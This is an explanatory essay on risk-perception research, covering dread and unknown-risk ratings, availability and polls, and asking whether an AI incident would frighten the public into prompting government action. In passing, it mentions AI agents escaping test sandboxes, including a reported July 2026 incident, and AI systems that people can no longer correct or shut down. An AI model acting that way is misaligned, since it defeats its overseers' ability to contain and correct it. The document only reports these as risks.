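# Dread, vividness and public fear in responses to AI incidents

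## The question and the terms it needs

Risk perception is people's own judgement of how dangerous something is, as distinct from a statistical estimate. Research on it grew out of an argument over nuclear power in the 1960s. Experts declared the reactors safe, but much of the public still feared them, and researchers set out to learn why. Psychologists found that people's fear of a hazard depends less on how many deaths it is expected to cause than on qualities such as dread, unfamiliarity and vivid imagery. In some studies, it also depended on whether the victims were identifiable individuals. These findings bear on the question of which events involving artificial intelligence (AI) would frighten the public. The question matters because many people expect governments to act on the most advanced AI systems only after such an event.

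Some of the people who hold this expectation run AI companies. In NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*, Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, says the chief executive of one such company told him privately that a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl would be the best case, because it would get governments to regulate. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reports for the news site Axios that executives at several companies think regulation has no chance of passing in the United States at present, and that they want to shape the laws politicians will turn to after a first catastrophic event. They think this event is most likely to be a large cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet or even power and water. Many industry insiders told Axios in October 2026 that they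 expected a major event within six to twelve months, though a spokesperson for OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, said the company does not treat its scenarios as inevitable. Russell does not name the executive, and most of Curi's informants are anonymous. Their accounts are decent evidence of what insiders expect, but they are not evidence that a frightened public would get a government to act.

### The chain from event to state action

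The expectation packs four steps into one:

1. An event occurs.
2. Individuals perceive it, which means that they hear of it, connect it with AI and judge it dangerous.
3. Alarm spreads from person to person, through news coverage, conversation and the statements of politicians and campaigners, until people know that others share it.
4. Government acts.

The kind of power cut Curi's executives have in mind shows how the process can stop at any of these steps. Suppose someone uses an AI system to attack the computers that control a city's electricity. If the grid operator catches the intrusion early, the lights stay on and the public has nothing to react to. If the lights go out but engineers blame faulty equipment, a million people live through an AI disaster without recognizing it as one. If residents learn the cause and become afraid, their fear may not spread beyond the city because a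 war dominates the news that week. Even if the whole country becomes afraid, the legislature may deadlock.

The arithmetic of a chain is unforgiving. The chance that all four steps happen is the chance of the event, times the chance that people perceive it if it happens, times the chance that alarm spreads if they do, times the chance that government acts on the alarm. With an even chance at each step, the whole has a chance of one in sixteen. With an 80 percent chance at each step it still comes to only about 41 percent. (Nobody has measured the real values, and these are for illustration.)

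A complete chain may also lead to an outcome its advocates did not want. *Will there be warning shots?* describes an imagined case in which a terrorist uses AI to make a devastating bioweapon, and AI companies then argue that they must rush to build a better AI for pandemic defence. A government that agreed with them would be acting out of alarm, but it would also be speeding up the technology that alarmed it. Whether a government acts is therefore a separate question from what it does.

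A link in the chain can also occur without the one before it. People can read AI into events in which it had no part. Mint's *How to stop doomscrolling about AI* lists an attack on freezer systems at European supermarkets and a shutdown at American airports, and states that AI neither caused nor enabled them but that they still seem like omens. That is one writer's impression, but it shows how perception could come before any AI event. Governments can also act without public alarm, as the United States did when it built the atomic bomb in secret on the advice of scientists and officials. The four-step chain is the route to state action that depends on public fear, and there are several others.

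### Estimated risk and perceived risk

An estimated risk is calculated, in its simplest form, by multiplying the probability of a harm by its size. A hazard that is certain to kill 100 people a year and one with a 1 percent chance each year of killing 10,000 both have an estimated risk of 100 expected deaths a year. A perceived risk is how dangerous people think a hazard is, and they may think one of these two is much more dangerous than the other.

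A gap between public fear and estimated risk does not prove the public wrong. A count of expected deaths leaves out matters that people may reasonably care about, such as whether the victims agreed to run the risk. The estimate may also be poor. Statisticians can estimate road deaths closely because they have a long record of them. No such record exists for an AI catastrophe, so any figure for its probability is a judgement, and experts' judgements differ enormously. There is therefore no reliable number for "the real risk" to compare with public fear of AI.

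### Concern, worry, fear, anger and salience

These words name different things, though journalists and survey writers often use them interchangeably. The differences affect what a person is likely to do.

Concern is the judgement that something is a problem and deserves attention. A person can be concerned calmly, and about many things at once. Worry is repeated, unpleasant thinking about what may go wrong. It takes time, so a person can worry about only a limited number of things. Fear is an emotion about a threat that feels close, and it brings an urge to escape or find protection. Anger is an emotion about a wrong that the angry person blames on someone, and it brings a wish to stop or punish them.

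Salience is how prominent an issue is in people's minds without prompting, which is different from how worried they say they are when asked.

A nurse might tell a pollster that she is concerned about AI and lie awake worrying about her mortgage. She might feel fear when the monitors on her ward go dark, and anger the next day when she learns that the hospital ignored a warning about its software. If a friend asks her that evening what is wrong with the country, she may talk about rents, and this answer, rather than the one she gave the pollster, shows which issue is salient to her.

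Fear and anger are the hardest pair to distinguish after a disaster, because the same event can arouse both. The revolt Curi describes targets the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, and President Trump for his reluctance to regulate, so the public in that account is at least partly angry. Resignations and lawsuits might satisfy an angry public, whereas a frightened one would presumably want to know that the disaster could not happen again.

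### How a poll can find much concern and little salience

Two American surveys from September 2026 give very different impressions of public concern about AI. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent of adults were very concerned (38 percent) or somewhat concerned (35 percent) that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In Gallup's *Most Important Problem* series, people name the country's most important problem in their own words, and in September about 1 percent gave an answer that Gallup files under the advancement of computers and technology. AI has no category of its own, and a reply about AI and jobs, for instance, may well be filed under another heading. The 1 percent is therefore a rough guide, but even a generous correction would leave it far below 73 percent.

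The results are compatible because the two tasks differ. Quinnipiac's interviewers named the danger and asked respondents how concerned they were. Respondents could say "somewhat concerned" without ranking AI against other problems. The wording also made concern easy to express, since it was about what future systems could "potentially" do. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a hundred could sincerely say she was very concerned. Gallup's respondents have to think of AI unaided, ahead of prices, immigration and whatever is in the news.

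Between these extremes lies the kind of question that names an issue but asks about its weight. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) gives the results of one, from an AP-NORC survey of 1,119 adults in October:

| Issue | Share naming it among the most important for their vote |
|---|---|
| The economy | 85% |
| Cost of living | 84% |
| Health care | 69% |
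| The Iran war | 64% |
| Artificial intelligence | 35% |

Respondents could name several issues, so the shares add up to far more than 100 percent, and AI could be named more easily than in Gallup's survey. The 35 percent share is low compared with Quinnipiac's figure and high compared with Gallup's, but the figures could differ this way even if nobody changed their mind between surveys. The organisations polled different people on different days, so the exact gaps between the figures mean little. The large differences probably come mostly from the form of the question.

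The kind of concern that Quinnipiac measured belongs to the second link in the chain. It indicates that individuals see a danger, but not that they talk about it or would vote on it. A politician has less reason to act quickly on a danger that voters mention only when a pollster brings it up.

### AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little human direction. An ordinary chatbot produces a reply and stops, but in an agent, the surrounding software treats the model's output as an instruction, such as to open a web page, run code or send a message. The software carries out the instruction and feeds the result back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the system completes the task or someone stops it. For example, an agent asked to book a cheap flight can search the airlines' sites, compare fares, fill in the form and pay.

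The same cycle can produce steps that the operators did not foresee, and the software may execute them before anyone reviews them. Developers therefore test agents in sandboxes, which are computing environments closed off from the outside world. These barriers sometimes fail, as they did in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, which Mint refers to.

### Catastrophic risk and proximate harm

Catastrophic risk from AI covers mass-casualty misuse, loss of human control, and extinction. Mass-casualty misuse means that people use AI to kill on a large scale, for example by getting its help to make a dangerous pathogen. Loss of human control means that AI systems act against what people want and people can no longer correct them or shut them down. Extinction, the death of all human beings, could result from either misuse or loss of control, though a loss of control need not kill anyone at first.

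The public can distinguish between people using AI to cause harm and AI causing harm on its own. When the Quinnipiac University Poll asked which worried people more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous agents doing so. The planning Curi describes also covers both a swarm of agents that escapes from a company's test environment and a "bad actor" who finds new uses for models already on the market.

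Misuse is not always catastrophic. To show what one person can do, Curi cites a hacker who allegedly used AI tools to steal the data of tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers, a serious crime with no deaths. Journalists and executives also use the word "catastrophic" more broadly than researchers on extreme risks tend to. Curi's executives would consider a week without banking or internet access a catastrophe even if everyone survived.

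A proximate harm is one that people can picture happening to themselves or their family soon, such as losing a job. A harm can be proximate in this sense whatever its size or likelihood. The American national debt is enormous but remote. Rowland (2026), in *Poll*, reports on an October survey in which registered voters picked their top three issues from a list of 21. Inflation made the top three for 46 percent, and the national debt and government spending did for 13 percent, in a year when the government spent more on net interest than on national defence. Karlyn Bowman, who has studied public opinion since the 1970s, told Rowland that everyone feels rising prices, while people do not think about the debt in their daily lives. The comparison is only suggestive for AI, and it does not isolate the effect of nearness, since inflation was damaging household budgets at the time.

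AI also has near and remote harms. A data centre planned for the edge of town is easy to picture, and EconoTimes reports that 72 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents opposed having one in their community. Tamilla Triantoro, a professor at Quinnipiac's business school, said that AI "faces a public acceptance test when it acquires a physical address". Job loss is another near harm, while extinction is a remote one for most people. But a catastrophe can become near, as the pandemic did in the spring of 2020, when many people could picture it killing their parents within weeks.

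### Warning shots and mobilization

In discussions of AI, a warning shot is an incident short of catastrophe that makes people take larger AI dangers seriously. The phrase comes from gunfire meant to warn rather than hit, though an AI warning shot need not be intended as a warning. According to *What is a "warning shot"?*, some people apply the term to any AI-caused event that inspires concern, while others reserve it for events with disastrous consequences such as mass death. An agent's failed attempt to escape its sandbox could count only under the broader usage.

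A warning shot is defined partly by its effect on people, so an incident that everybody ignores does not count as one, and the claim that warning shots make people take AI more seriously is true by definition. The claim that a particular kind of incident would have this effect is worth testing, and writers on AI risk dispute it. *The myth of AI "warning shots" as cavalry*, for example, argues that people must already understand what a disaster signifies before it can serve as a warning.

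Mobilization is a government's rapid commitment of money, law or new institutions to meet a threat. A speech or a committee hearing does not count. A crash programme to build more powerful AI would count as much as a ban, if its purpose was to meet a threat. The usual precedents are Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in October 1957, and the attacks of 11 September 2001. The United States government mobilized after both, but how much public fear influenced its decisions is disputed.

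## How dread and unfamiliarity are measured, and where AI falls

Most of the evidence that people fear some hazards out of proportion to their death tolls comes from the psychometric paradigm, in which people rate many hazards on many qualities and researchers look for a few dimensions that explain the ratings. They usually find two, dread risk and unknown risk. A hazard is high in dread risk if people see it as catastrophic, fatal, involuntary and uncontrollable, and high in unknown risk if they see it as new, unobservable, delayed in its effects or poorly understood by science.

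The method grew out of a dispute over how much risk a society should accept. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to answer that question using statistics on accidents and benefits. As Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein recount in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, Starr assumed that society had already found a near-optimal balance between the two by trial and error. He concluded that the public would accept risks about 1,000 times greater from voluntary activities such as skiing than from involuntary hazards such as food preservatives, if the benefits were equal. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues doubted his assumption, so in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978) they asked people directly about the risks they would accept.

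### From ratings to two dimensions

The participants in 1978 were members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands. They judged 30 activities and technologies, among them swimming, smoking, vaccinations and nuclear power. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study in 2013 with nearly the same instructions. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Some participants judge the risk of dying from each item. They give the least risky item a 10, and an item that seems twice as risky a 20. The others judge benefits in the same way.
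2. All participants say whether the present risk of each item is acceptable and, if it is not, how many times safer the item would have to be.
3. All participants rate each item from 1 to 7 on nine qualities, such as how far a person can control the risk.
4. The researchers average the ratings, which leaves nine scores for each hazard.
5. They use factor analysis to reduce the nine scores to two.

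The table shows Fox-Glassman and Weber's average ratings for three of the hazards. Two of their scales run from alarming to reassuring, and the table reverses them so that a higher number always means a more alarming answer.

| Quality (7 = most) | Nuclear power | Motor vehicles | Food colouring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary | 5.1 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Uncontrollable | 5.8 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Kills many at once | 6.0 | 4.1 | 2.6 |
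| Dreaded | 5.3 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| Certain to be fatal | 5.7 | 4.7 | 2.6 |
| *Average of these five* | *5.6* | *3.6* | *2.9* |
| Delayed | 4.4 | 2.2 | 5.7 |
| Unknown to those exposed | 3.6 | 2.1 | 5.0 |
| Unknown to science | 2.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| New | 4.3 | 2.3 | 3.9 |
| *Average of these four* | *3.7* | *2.2* | *4.5* |
| Perceived risk of dying (lowest item = 10) | 64 | 50 | 17 |

The average of the first five qualities is a rough dread score, and the average of the last four is a rough unknown score. Nuclear power has by far the highest dread score of the three. Food colouring has the highest unknown score, but people do not consider it deadly.

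Factor analysis groups the nine qualities by how their scores rise and fall together across hazards. In Fox-Glassman and Weber's data, people usually thought the hazards they dreaded were also fatal (a correlation of 0.75) and catastrophic (0.68). Hazards that were poorly understood by the people exposed to them were usually less well understood by scientists too (0.85). The analysis produces a few new scores, called factors, that account for as much of this pattern as possible. A quality's loading is its correlation with a factor. The loadings on the dread factor, ignoring signs, were 0.90 for dread, 0.88 for lack of control, 0.85 for killing many at once, 0.67 for fatality and 0.65 for lack of choice.

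Squaring a loading gives the share of a quality's variation that the factor accounts for. For the dread ratings this is 0.90 × 0.90, or 81 percent. Averaged over all nine qualities, the share was 37 percent for the dread factor and 47 percent for the unknown factor, so two numbers per hazard preserved 84 percent of the variation in nine. (A true factor score gives each quality its own weight, whereas the averages in the table weight them equally.)

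Fischhoff and colleagues originally called the two factors "severity" and "technological risk". The terms "dread risk" and "unknown risk" became familiar through later work such as Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987), which presented the research as a way for policymakers to anticipate public responses to hazards.

### What dread predicts

Slovic and colleagues report that a hazard's place on the two dimensions predicts quite well how risky laypeople think it is and how they want government to treat it. Dread matters most. The higher a hazard scores on it, the riskier people judge the hazard, the more they want its risk reduced, and the stricter the regulation they favour.

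Experts' judgements of risk depend much less on dread than laypeople's do, and follow the number of deaths they expect in a year. When asked to estimate annual deaths, laypeople give answers somewhat like the technical estimates, so ignorance of death tolls does not seem to explain the difference. But their judgements of "risk" also include the potential for catastrophe and the threat to future generations. An engineer and a local resident who disagree about the risk of a reactor may expect similar numbers of deaths but mean different things by "risk".

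Fox-Glassman and Weber's replication supports the link between dread and perceived risk. Dread and unfamiliarity together predicted 60 percent of the variation in perceived risk across the 30 hazards. Higher dread scores went with higher perceived risk, but higher unknown scores went with *lower* perceived risk, to about the same degree. Handguns, whose dangers are well known, were rated the riskiest. One likely reason is that participants rated the risk of dying, and familiar hazards have a longer record of killing people. Whatever the reason, we shouldn't assume that a technology frightens people simply because it is unfamiliar.

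The replication also found a weaker link between perceived risk and the demand for action. In 1978 people wanted the largest risk reductions for the hazards they thought riskiest, with correlations of 0.75 and 0.66 in the two groups. In 2013 the correlations were 0.25 and 0.19, too small to distinguish from zero. Participants rated the risk of handguns highest, at 77, but on average considered it about acceptable. They rated motor vehicles at 50 but wanted them to be five to eight times safer. Fox-Glassman and Weber had usable answers from only 75 people, and they asked how many times safer something should be, not how strictly government should regulate it. Still, Americans may be able to regard something as very dangerous for decades without wanting much done about it.

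### Signal value

Death tolls also proved a poor guide to what happens after an accident. Analysts had proposed measuring the social cost of an accident that kills *N* people as *N*^α. If α is greater than 1, one large accident is worse than many small ones with the same total number of deaths. With α = 2, a single accident that kills 100 people has a social cost of 10,000, while 100 accidents that kill one person each have a combined social cost of 100.

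Slovic and colleagues thought no formula of this kind could work, and their main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. It caused no immediate deaths, and experts expected few if any later deaths from cancer. With *N* at or near zero, the formula gives a result at or near zero for any plausible α. Yet the accident greatly affected the structure and viability of the entire nuclear industry.

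They suggested that the formula leaves out an accident's signal value, which is how far people take it as a sign of worse to come, regardless of the damage it did. People learn little from a coach crash that kills 20 people, because they already know that coaches crash. A leak at a new kind of plant may persuade people that the operators do not understand the technology, even if nobody is hurt. Signal value is higher when people think a technology is poorly understood, so it depends on unknown risk as well as on dread.

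This could explain how unfamiliarity can go with low perceived risk in ordinary times and still matter a great deal after an accident. People who know little about a technology may have no strong view of its dangers until something goes wrong, then change their minds quickly. This is a conjecture, and Three Mile Island is not an independent test of it, because Slovic and colleagues developed the idea partly to explain that accident.

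When people take an incident as a signal of wider danger, which other hazards they come to fear also seems to depend on which ones they see as similar. Slovic and colleagues describe work by Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky, who asked people to compare hazards directly. Participants judged homicide to be similar to war and terrorism, although its ratings on the various qualities were very different from theirs. Johnson and Tversky noted that after someone poisoned capsules of the painkiller Tylenol, the public appeared to become afraid of other over-the-counter medicines but not of foods, which a poisoner could tamper with just as easily. A map of hazards by dread and unknown risk would not have predicted that difference.

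### How well the two dimensions hold up

Fox-Glassman and Weber recruited their participants online from across the United States, and these people ranked the 30 hazards in much the same order as the Oregonians had 35 years earlier. The rank correlation was 0.83 for perceived risk and 0.91 for benefits. Two factors again accounted for most of the variation in the nine qualities, but their balance had changed:

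| Share of variation in the nine qualities | 1978 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Dread risk | 21% | 37% |
| Unknown risk | 59% | 47% |

The makeup of the dread factor also changed. In 1978 it consisted mostly of fatality (a loading of 0.91). The rating of dread itself loaded slightly more on the unknown factor (0.67) than on the dread factor (0.60), and control and choice hardly loaded on the dread factor at all. By 2013 all three had moved onto it. Fox-Glassman and Weber suggest that round-the-clock news may have strengthened dread, while greater knowledge of the hazards weakened the unknown factor. Nuclear power, once an outlier on both factors, had fallen to tenth of 30 on unknown risk. Fox-Glassman and Weber caution that both samples were too small for a statistical comparison of the factors. The two groups were also very different, so the growth of dread may have little to do with the passage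 of time.

Later studies raise doubts about whether there are two dimensions. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) reports an analysis of how Americans rated COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against each. Ratings of catastrophe, dread and fatality grouped together for all four, as did ratings of the public's ignorance and of scientists' ignorance. For two of the four, however, lack of control and lack of choice formed a third factor.

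*Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2024) found an even looser structure with a much longer list of hazards. Its Basel Risk Norms contain ratings of 1,004 sources of risk by several thousand people. The dominant dimension, made up largely of dread and fatality, correlated with perceived risk at 0.82. The second dimension accounted for barely more variation than the third, fourth or fifth. Novelty and ignorance, which should have formed the unknown factor, were related at least as strongly to the dominant dimension as to the second.

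The two-axis map therefore depends partly on which hazards a researcher includes. The ratings themselves are more robust. Without being reduced to factors, the nine qualities together predicted about 82 percent of the variation in perceived risk across Hussain and colleagues' 1,004 hazards. Someone who wants to know whether a new hazard will frighten people can reasonably ask people to rate it on the nine qualities without assuming exactly two underlying dimensions.

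#### The problem of averages

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg objected that such percentages are inflated because they describe averages across people. In a hypothetical example, each person's rating of a hazard is the sum of a view that everyone shares and a personal deviation from it. The shared views have a variance of 1 across hazards, the personal deviations have a variance of 3, and dread explains 80 percent of the variation in the shared views. Dread then explains only 0.8 / (1 + 3), or 20 percent, of the variation in individual ratings. Averaging over 75 people cuts the variance of the deviations from 3 to 0.04, so dread explains 0.8 / 1.04, or 77 percent, of the variation in the average ratings. The percentage rises because averaging removes most of the disagreement between people, even though each person's ratings are no more predictable than before.

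Data from individuals show weaker relationships. In *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025) had 300 Italian workers rate seven digital threats. The correlation between how much people dreaded a threat and how risky they thought it was ranged from 0.26 to 0.47 across the threats, so dread accounted for 7 to 22 percent of the differences between people in perceived risk.

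These figures do not contradict the high percentages from averages. Averages show which hazards a public fears more than others, while correlations within a single threat show which people fear it more than others do. Fox-Glassman and Weber accept that averaging makes individuals look more consistent than they probably are, but defend it as a way to get a broad view of many hazards. That defence seems fair for comparing AI harms with one another, but averages do not help estimate how many people an incident would alarm. That number also matters because alarm spreads from person to person.

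#### Emotion or severity

A high dread score may only mean that people think the consequences would be grave, even though the word "dread" suggests an emotion. Griffiths (2015), in *Judging dread*, tested this with 1,838 respondents from 28 countries. Some answered emotionally worded questions about hazards and others answered neutral versions. The emotional wording was associated with differences mainly in the ratings of control and choice. Severity ratings did not differ with the wording, and severity influenced how people judged the consequences of a risk much more than control and choice did. Griffiths concluded that the dread factor is primarily an unemotional measure of severity, and that emotion belongs to a separate factor of control and choice. Control and choice also split off in half of the COVID-19 and mpox ratings, which makes the conclusion more believable.

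One of the nine questions does ask about emotion, specifically whether people can think about the risk calmly or have a gut reaction of great dread. Someone who already fears nuclear power may also be just as afraid whether the questionnaire's wording is emotional or dry, so the ratings could reflect feeling even if changing the wording doesn't change them.

Hussain and colleagues compared perceived risk with published measures of the fear, anger, sadness and other feelings that people attach to words. The correlations averaged 0.40, and they dropped by 0.25 once the researchers allowed for the nine psychometric ratings. The ratings must therefore capture much, but not all, of what people feel about hazards. But the hazards that upset people are very often the ones that kill, so these correlations cannot separate the effect of feelings from the effect of actual danger.

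If Griffiths is right, an incident that kills nobody would raise dread only to the extent that people thought a deadly one could follow. It might still arouse emotion by making people feel they had no control over the risk and had never agreed to it.

#### What the ratings leave out

Mary Douglas and Aaron Wildavsky objected in 1982 that the method measures what individuals think and ignores the social processes that determine which risks a society fears. Slovic and colleagues conceded that their studies leave some questions open, but maintained that they give policymakers important guidance. Both positions can be right, because the nine ratings describe how people perceive a hazard when asked about it but are little help in predicting whether people will talk about it or campaign against it.

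### Where people place AI

AI's measured scores on dread and unfamiliarity are less extreme than the high scores writers often assume. For example, Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, call AI prototypically high in novelty and low in perceived controllability.

Artificial intelligence is one of the 1,004 items in the Basel Risk Norms, but Hussain and colleagues do not discuss its scores. They finished collecting ratings on 10 October 2022, before ChatGPT's public launch, so the raters had not yet had the chance to use it.

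The same researchers could predict about 75 percent of the variation in perceived risk from free associations, the words that come to mind when people read a cue word. They do not report the associations for AI separately. If AI follows the general pattern, its perceived risk should depend partly on whether the term makes people think of a homework helper or a killer robot, and those associations could change quickly.

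#### Generative AI among digital threats

Carbone and colleagues collected their ratings in April 2025, when chatbots were in wide use. They asked the Italian workers about nearly the same nine qualities as in the American studies and averaged the answers into a dread score and an unknown score. All the scores run from 1 to 7.

| Threat | Overall risk | Dread risk | Unknown risk |
|---|---|---|---|
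| Online credential theft | 6.34 | 4.47 | 2.89 |
| Online identity theft | 6.28 | 4.60 | 3.36 |
| Malware | 6.27 | 4.73 | 2.99 |
| Phishing | 6.14 | 4.25 | 2.69 |
| Sharing information on social media | 5.35 | 4.26 | 3.56 |
| Generative AI | 3.94 | 4.39 | 4.50 |
| Internet browsing | 3.38 | 3.73 | 3.15 |

Of the seven threats, generative AI had by far the highest unknown score, but it came fourth on dread, and only internet browsing had a lower overall risk. As in Fox-Glassman and Weber's results, being unfamiliar did not make it seem dangerous. Among individual respondents, those who dreaded generative AI more also thought it riskier, with a correlation of 0.47, the strongest for any of the threats. The correlation between finding it unfamiliar and thinking it risky was close to zero (−0.05).

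Carbone and colleagues place generative AI in the quarter of their map where dread and unknown risk are both high relative to the other threats, but both of its scores are about half a point or less above the middle of the scale. Compared with American ratings from 2013, its dread score of 4.4 lies between those of motor vehicles (3.6) and nuclear power (5.6), and its unknown score of 4.5 equals that of food colouring. This comparison is only approximate, because the two groups lived in different countries and answered 12 years apart. Carbone and colleagues also asked how many people are exposed to a threat, while the Americans rated whether it kills many people at once.

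The sample was unusual too, since about half of the workers had jobs in information technology. A more important limit is that participants read a definition of generative AI as a technology that creates texts, images and videos, with ChatGPT and DALL·E as examples. They were probably thinking of a tool they used at work, so their answers are little evidence of how they would rate an AI system that attacked a power grid.

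#### Separate uses and harms

A single rating of "AI" combines things that people regard very differently. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Misalignments in AI Perception*, avoided the problem by writing 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years. They put them to 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic experts on AI, mostly from Germany. Each person rated 15 of the statements at random for likelihood, risk to themselves, benefit and overall value. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100. The table gives the average personal risk for some of the statements:

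| In ten years, AI … | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | 68 | 78 |
| supervises our private life | 67 | 65 |
| determines warfare | 66 | 72 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | 57 | 44 |
| destroys many jobs | 49 | 46 |
| destroys humanity | 42 | 31 |
| carries out medical diagnoses | 21 | 5 |
| threatens my professional future | 15 | −13 |
| serves as a conversation partner in elderly care | −6 | −23 |

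Each participant rated 15 statements, so about 230 members of the public and only about 25 experts rated any one statement. Differences of less than about ten points in the public's column mean little, and the experts' figures are even less precise. The gap between criminal misuse and care of the elderly is far too large to be chance.

The public considered the destruction of humanity less of a personal risk than surveillance, which is odd if they took the statement literally. They may have discounted it because on average they leaned towards thinking it would not happen, though across the 71 statements likelihood was only weakly correlated with risk ratings (0.15, which could be chance). On a scale of overall value that went as low as −100, they gave the end of humanity −43 and criminal misuse −66. It is hard to believe that anyone who pictured the end of humanity would prefer it to criminal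 misuse. Many respondents probably treated extinction as a film plot and answered quickly. Their ratings show that the bare phrase does not arouse much fear, but not how people would respond to an event that made extinction seem possible.

The public also rated the two statements about work differently, seeing considerable personal risk in AI destroying many jobs but very little in AI threatening their own professional future. Some of them will have been retired, as the sample included people up to the age of 85. Others may have expected the losses to fall on someone else. Carbone and colleagues found this kind of optimism about online threats, with both IT workers and other participants thinking themselves less at risk than people of the same age and skill. In 2024 many Germans apparently did not picture losing their own jobs to AI, so job loss was not a proximate harm for them.

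On average across the statements, the public saw more risk than the experts did (35 against 19) and less benefit (−5 against 15). The public also gave risk more weight in their overall opinion of AI. In Brauner and colleagues' statistical model, about five extra points of perceived benefit would offset a ten-point rise in perceived risk for the public, and about three would offset it for the experts. Benefit therefore counted for more than risk in both groups. People who saw more risk in AI also tended to see less benefit, more strongly among the public (a correlation of −0.64) than among experts (−0.30). Because the survey was taken at a single time, it cannot show whether fear of AI leads to dislike or the reverse.

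Brauner and colleagues did not ask about dread, choice or novelty, and Carbone and colleagues asked about them only for generative AI as a whole. So neither survey can show whether people would view a pathogen designed with AI more like nuclear power or more like food colouring. To find out, researchers would have to ask people the nine questions about each harm separately.

#### Differences between people

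Rafe and colleagues grouped 5,255 American adults by their patterns of answers to nine questions about AI, which are different from the nine psychometric questions. The largest group, "Concerned Pragmatists", made up 43 percent of the population. Another 29 percent showed "Extreme Alarm", 18 percent were "Moderate Skeptics" and 11 percent were "AI Ambivalent". The researchers chose the names and the number of groups. A population like this would have a moderate average level of concern even though more than a quarter of its members were very alarmed.

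The groups that were more concerned about AI also thought speeding, drunk driving and other road hazards were more serious problems where they lived. Their concern about AI may therefore partly reflect a general tendency to see danger.

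## Availability, vivid images and feeling

Psychometric ratings record how dangerous a hazard seems to people, but not why it seems that way. Psychologists have sought explanations partly in memory and imagination, because people tend to think a danger likely when examples of it come to mind easily, and partly in emotion, because feelings about a danger respond only weakly to its probability. Either account gives a reason to expect one spectacular AI accident to frighten people more than many quiet failures that do greater harm in total. There is much weaker evidence that vivid information persuades people better than dull information, though many advertisers and health campaigners assume it does.

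### How easily examples come to mind

Availability means judging how likely or common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman argued in *Availability* (1973) that this shortcut is usually sensible, because common things tend to be easier to recall than rare ones. It misleads people when something other than frequency makes examples easy to recall.

In one of their experiments, 152 people judged whether each of five consonants, K, L, N, R and V, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in the third position, and a typical text has twice as many words with K third as with K first. But 105 of the 152 people thought the first position was more common for most of the letters. People can search their memory by first letter far more easily than by third, so *king* comes to mind before *lake*. Paying people for accurate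 answers made no difference.

Another experiment is closer to the way people learn of dangers from the news. Participants heard a list of 39 names, 19 of very famous people of one sex and 20 of less famous people of the other. Some participants wrote down the names they remembered, on average 12.3 of the very famous ones and 8.4 of the less famous ones. Of the 99 who instead judged whether the list had more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex of the very famous people.

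### Judged causes of death

Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, looked for the same error in judgements of real dangers. They asked 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters in Eugene, Oregon, which of two causes kills more Americans. Strokes killed 85 percent more people than all accidents combined, but only 20 percent of the students and 23 percent of the League members chose strokes. Most students also thought that tornadoes killed more people than asthma, but asthma killed about 20 times as many.

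In a further experiment, the researchers told 39 students that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 people a year and asked them to estimate the deaths from 40 other causes. The table gives some of their average estimates. The last column gives the researchers' count of deaths reported in the local newspaper on 184 days of 1975.

| Cause | Actual deaths a year | Average estimate | Estimate relative to trend | Deaths in the newspaper |
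|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 1.8 | 36 |
| Lightning | 107 | 128 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 2.1 | 278 |
| Suicide | 24,600 | 6,675 | 1.4 | 29 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 0.3 | 0 |
| All accidents | 112,750 | 86,537 | 6.8 | 715 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 0.5 | 12 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 0.5 | 49 |

The estimates cover a much narrower range than the actual death tolls. Students generally guessed too high for causes that killed fewer than about 800 people a year and too low for the rest. Availability may not explain this pattern, since people who are unsure and guess near the middle will also produce it. To adjust for the pattern, the fourth column divides each estimate by the value that a curve fitted to all the causes predicts for that death toll. A value of 2 means that students gave twice the estimate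 typical for a cause that kills that many people.

The students put homicides at less than half their true number, although popular accounts often say that people overestimate murder. They overestimated homicide only relative to causes that were about as deadly, such as emphysema and suicide. The distinction matters when a society is choosing which dangers to deal with first, because the ranking is then more important than the totals.

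### News coverage

The newspaper in Eugene reported almost ten times as many deaths from homicide as from suicide, and gave the homicides 15 times the space, though suicide was more common. In six months of issues, it reported no deaths from diabetes or breast cancer. Lichtenstein and colleagues compared eight measures with the students' deviations from the trend. The number of deaths reported in the newspaper was the best single predictor, with a correlation of 0.59, and accounted for about a third of the variation in those deviations.

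That is a strong relationship for such a crude measure, but it does not prove that the newspaper caused the errors. Editors and readers may find the same deaths interesting. A count of one local paper also leaves out television and conversation.

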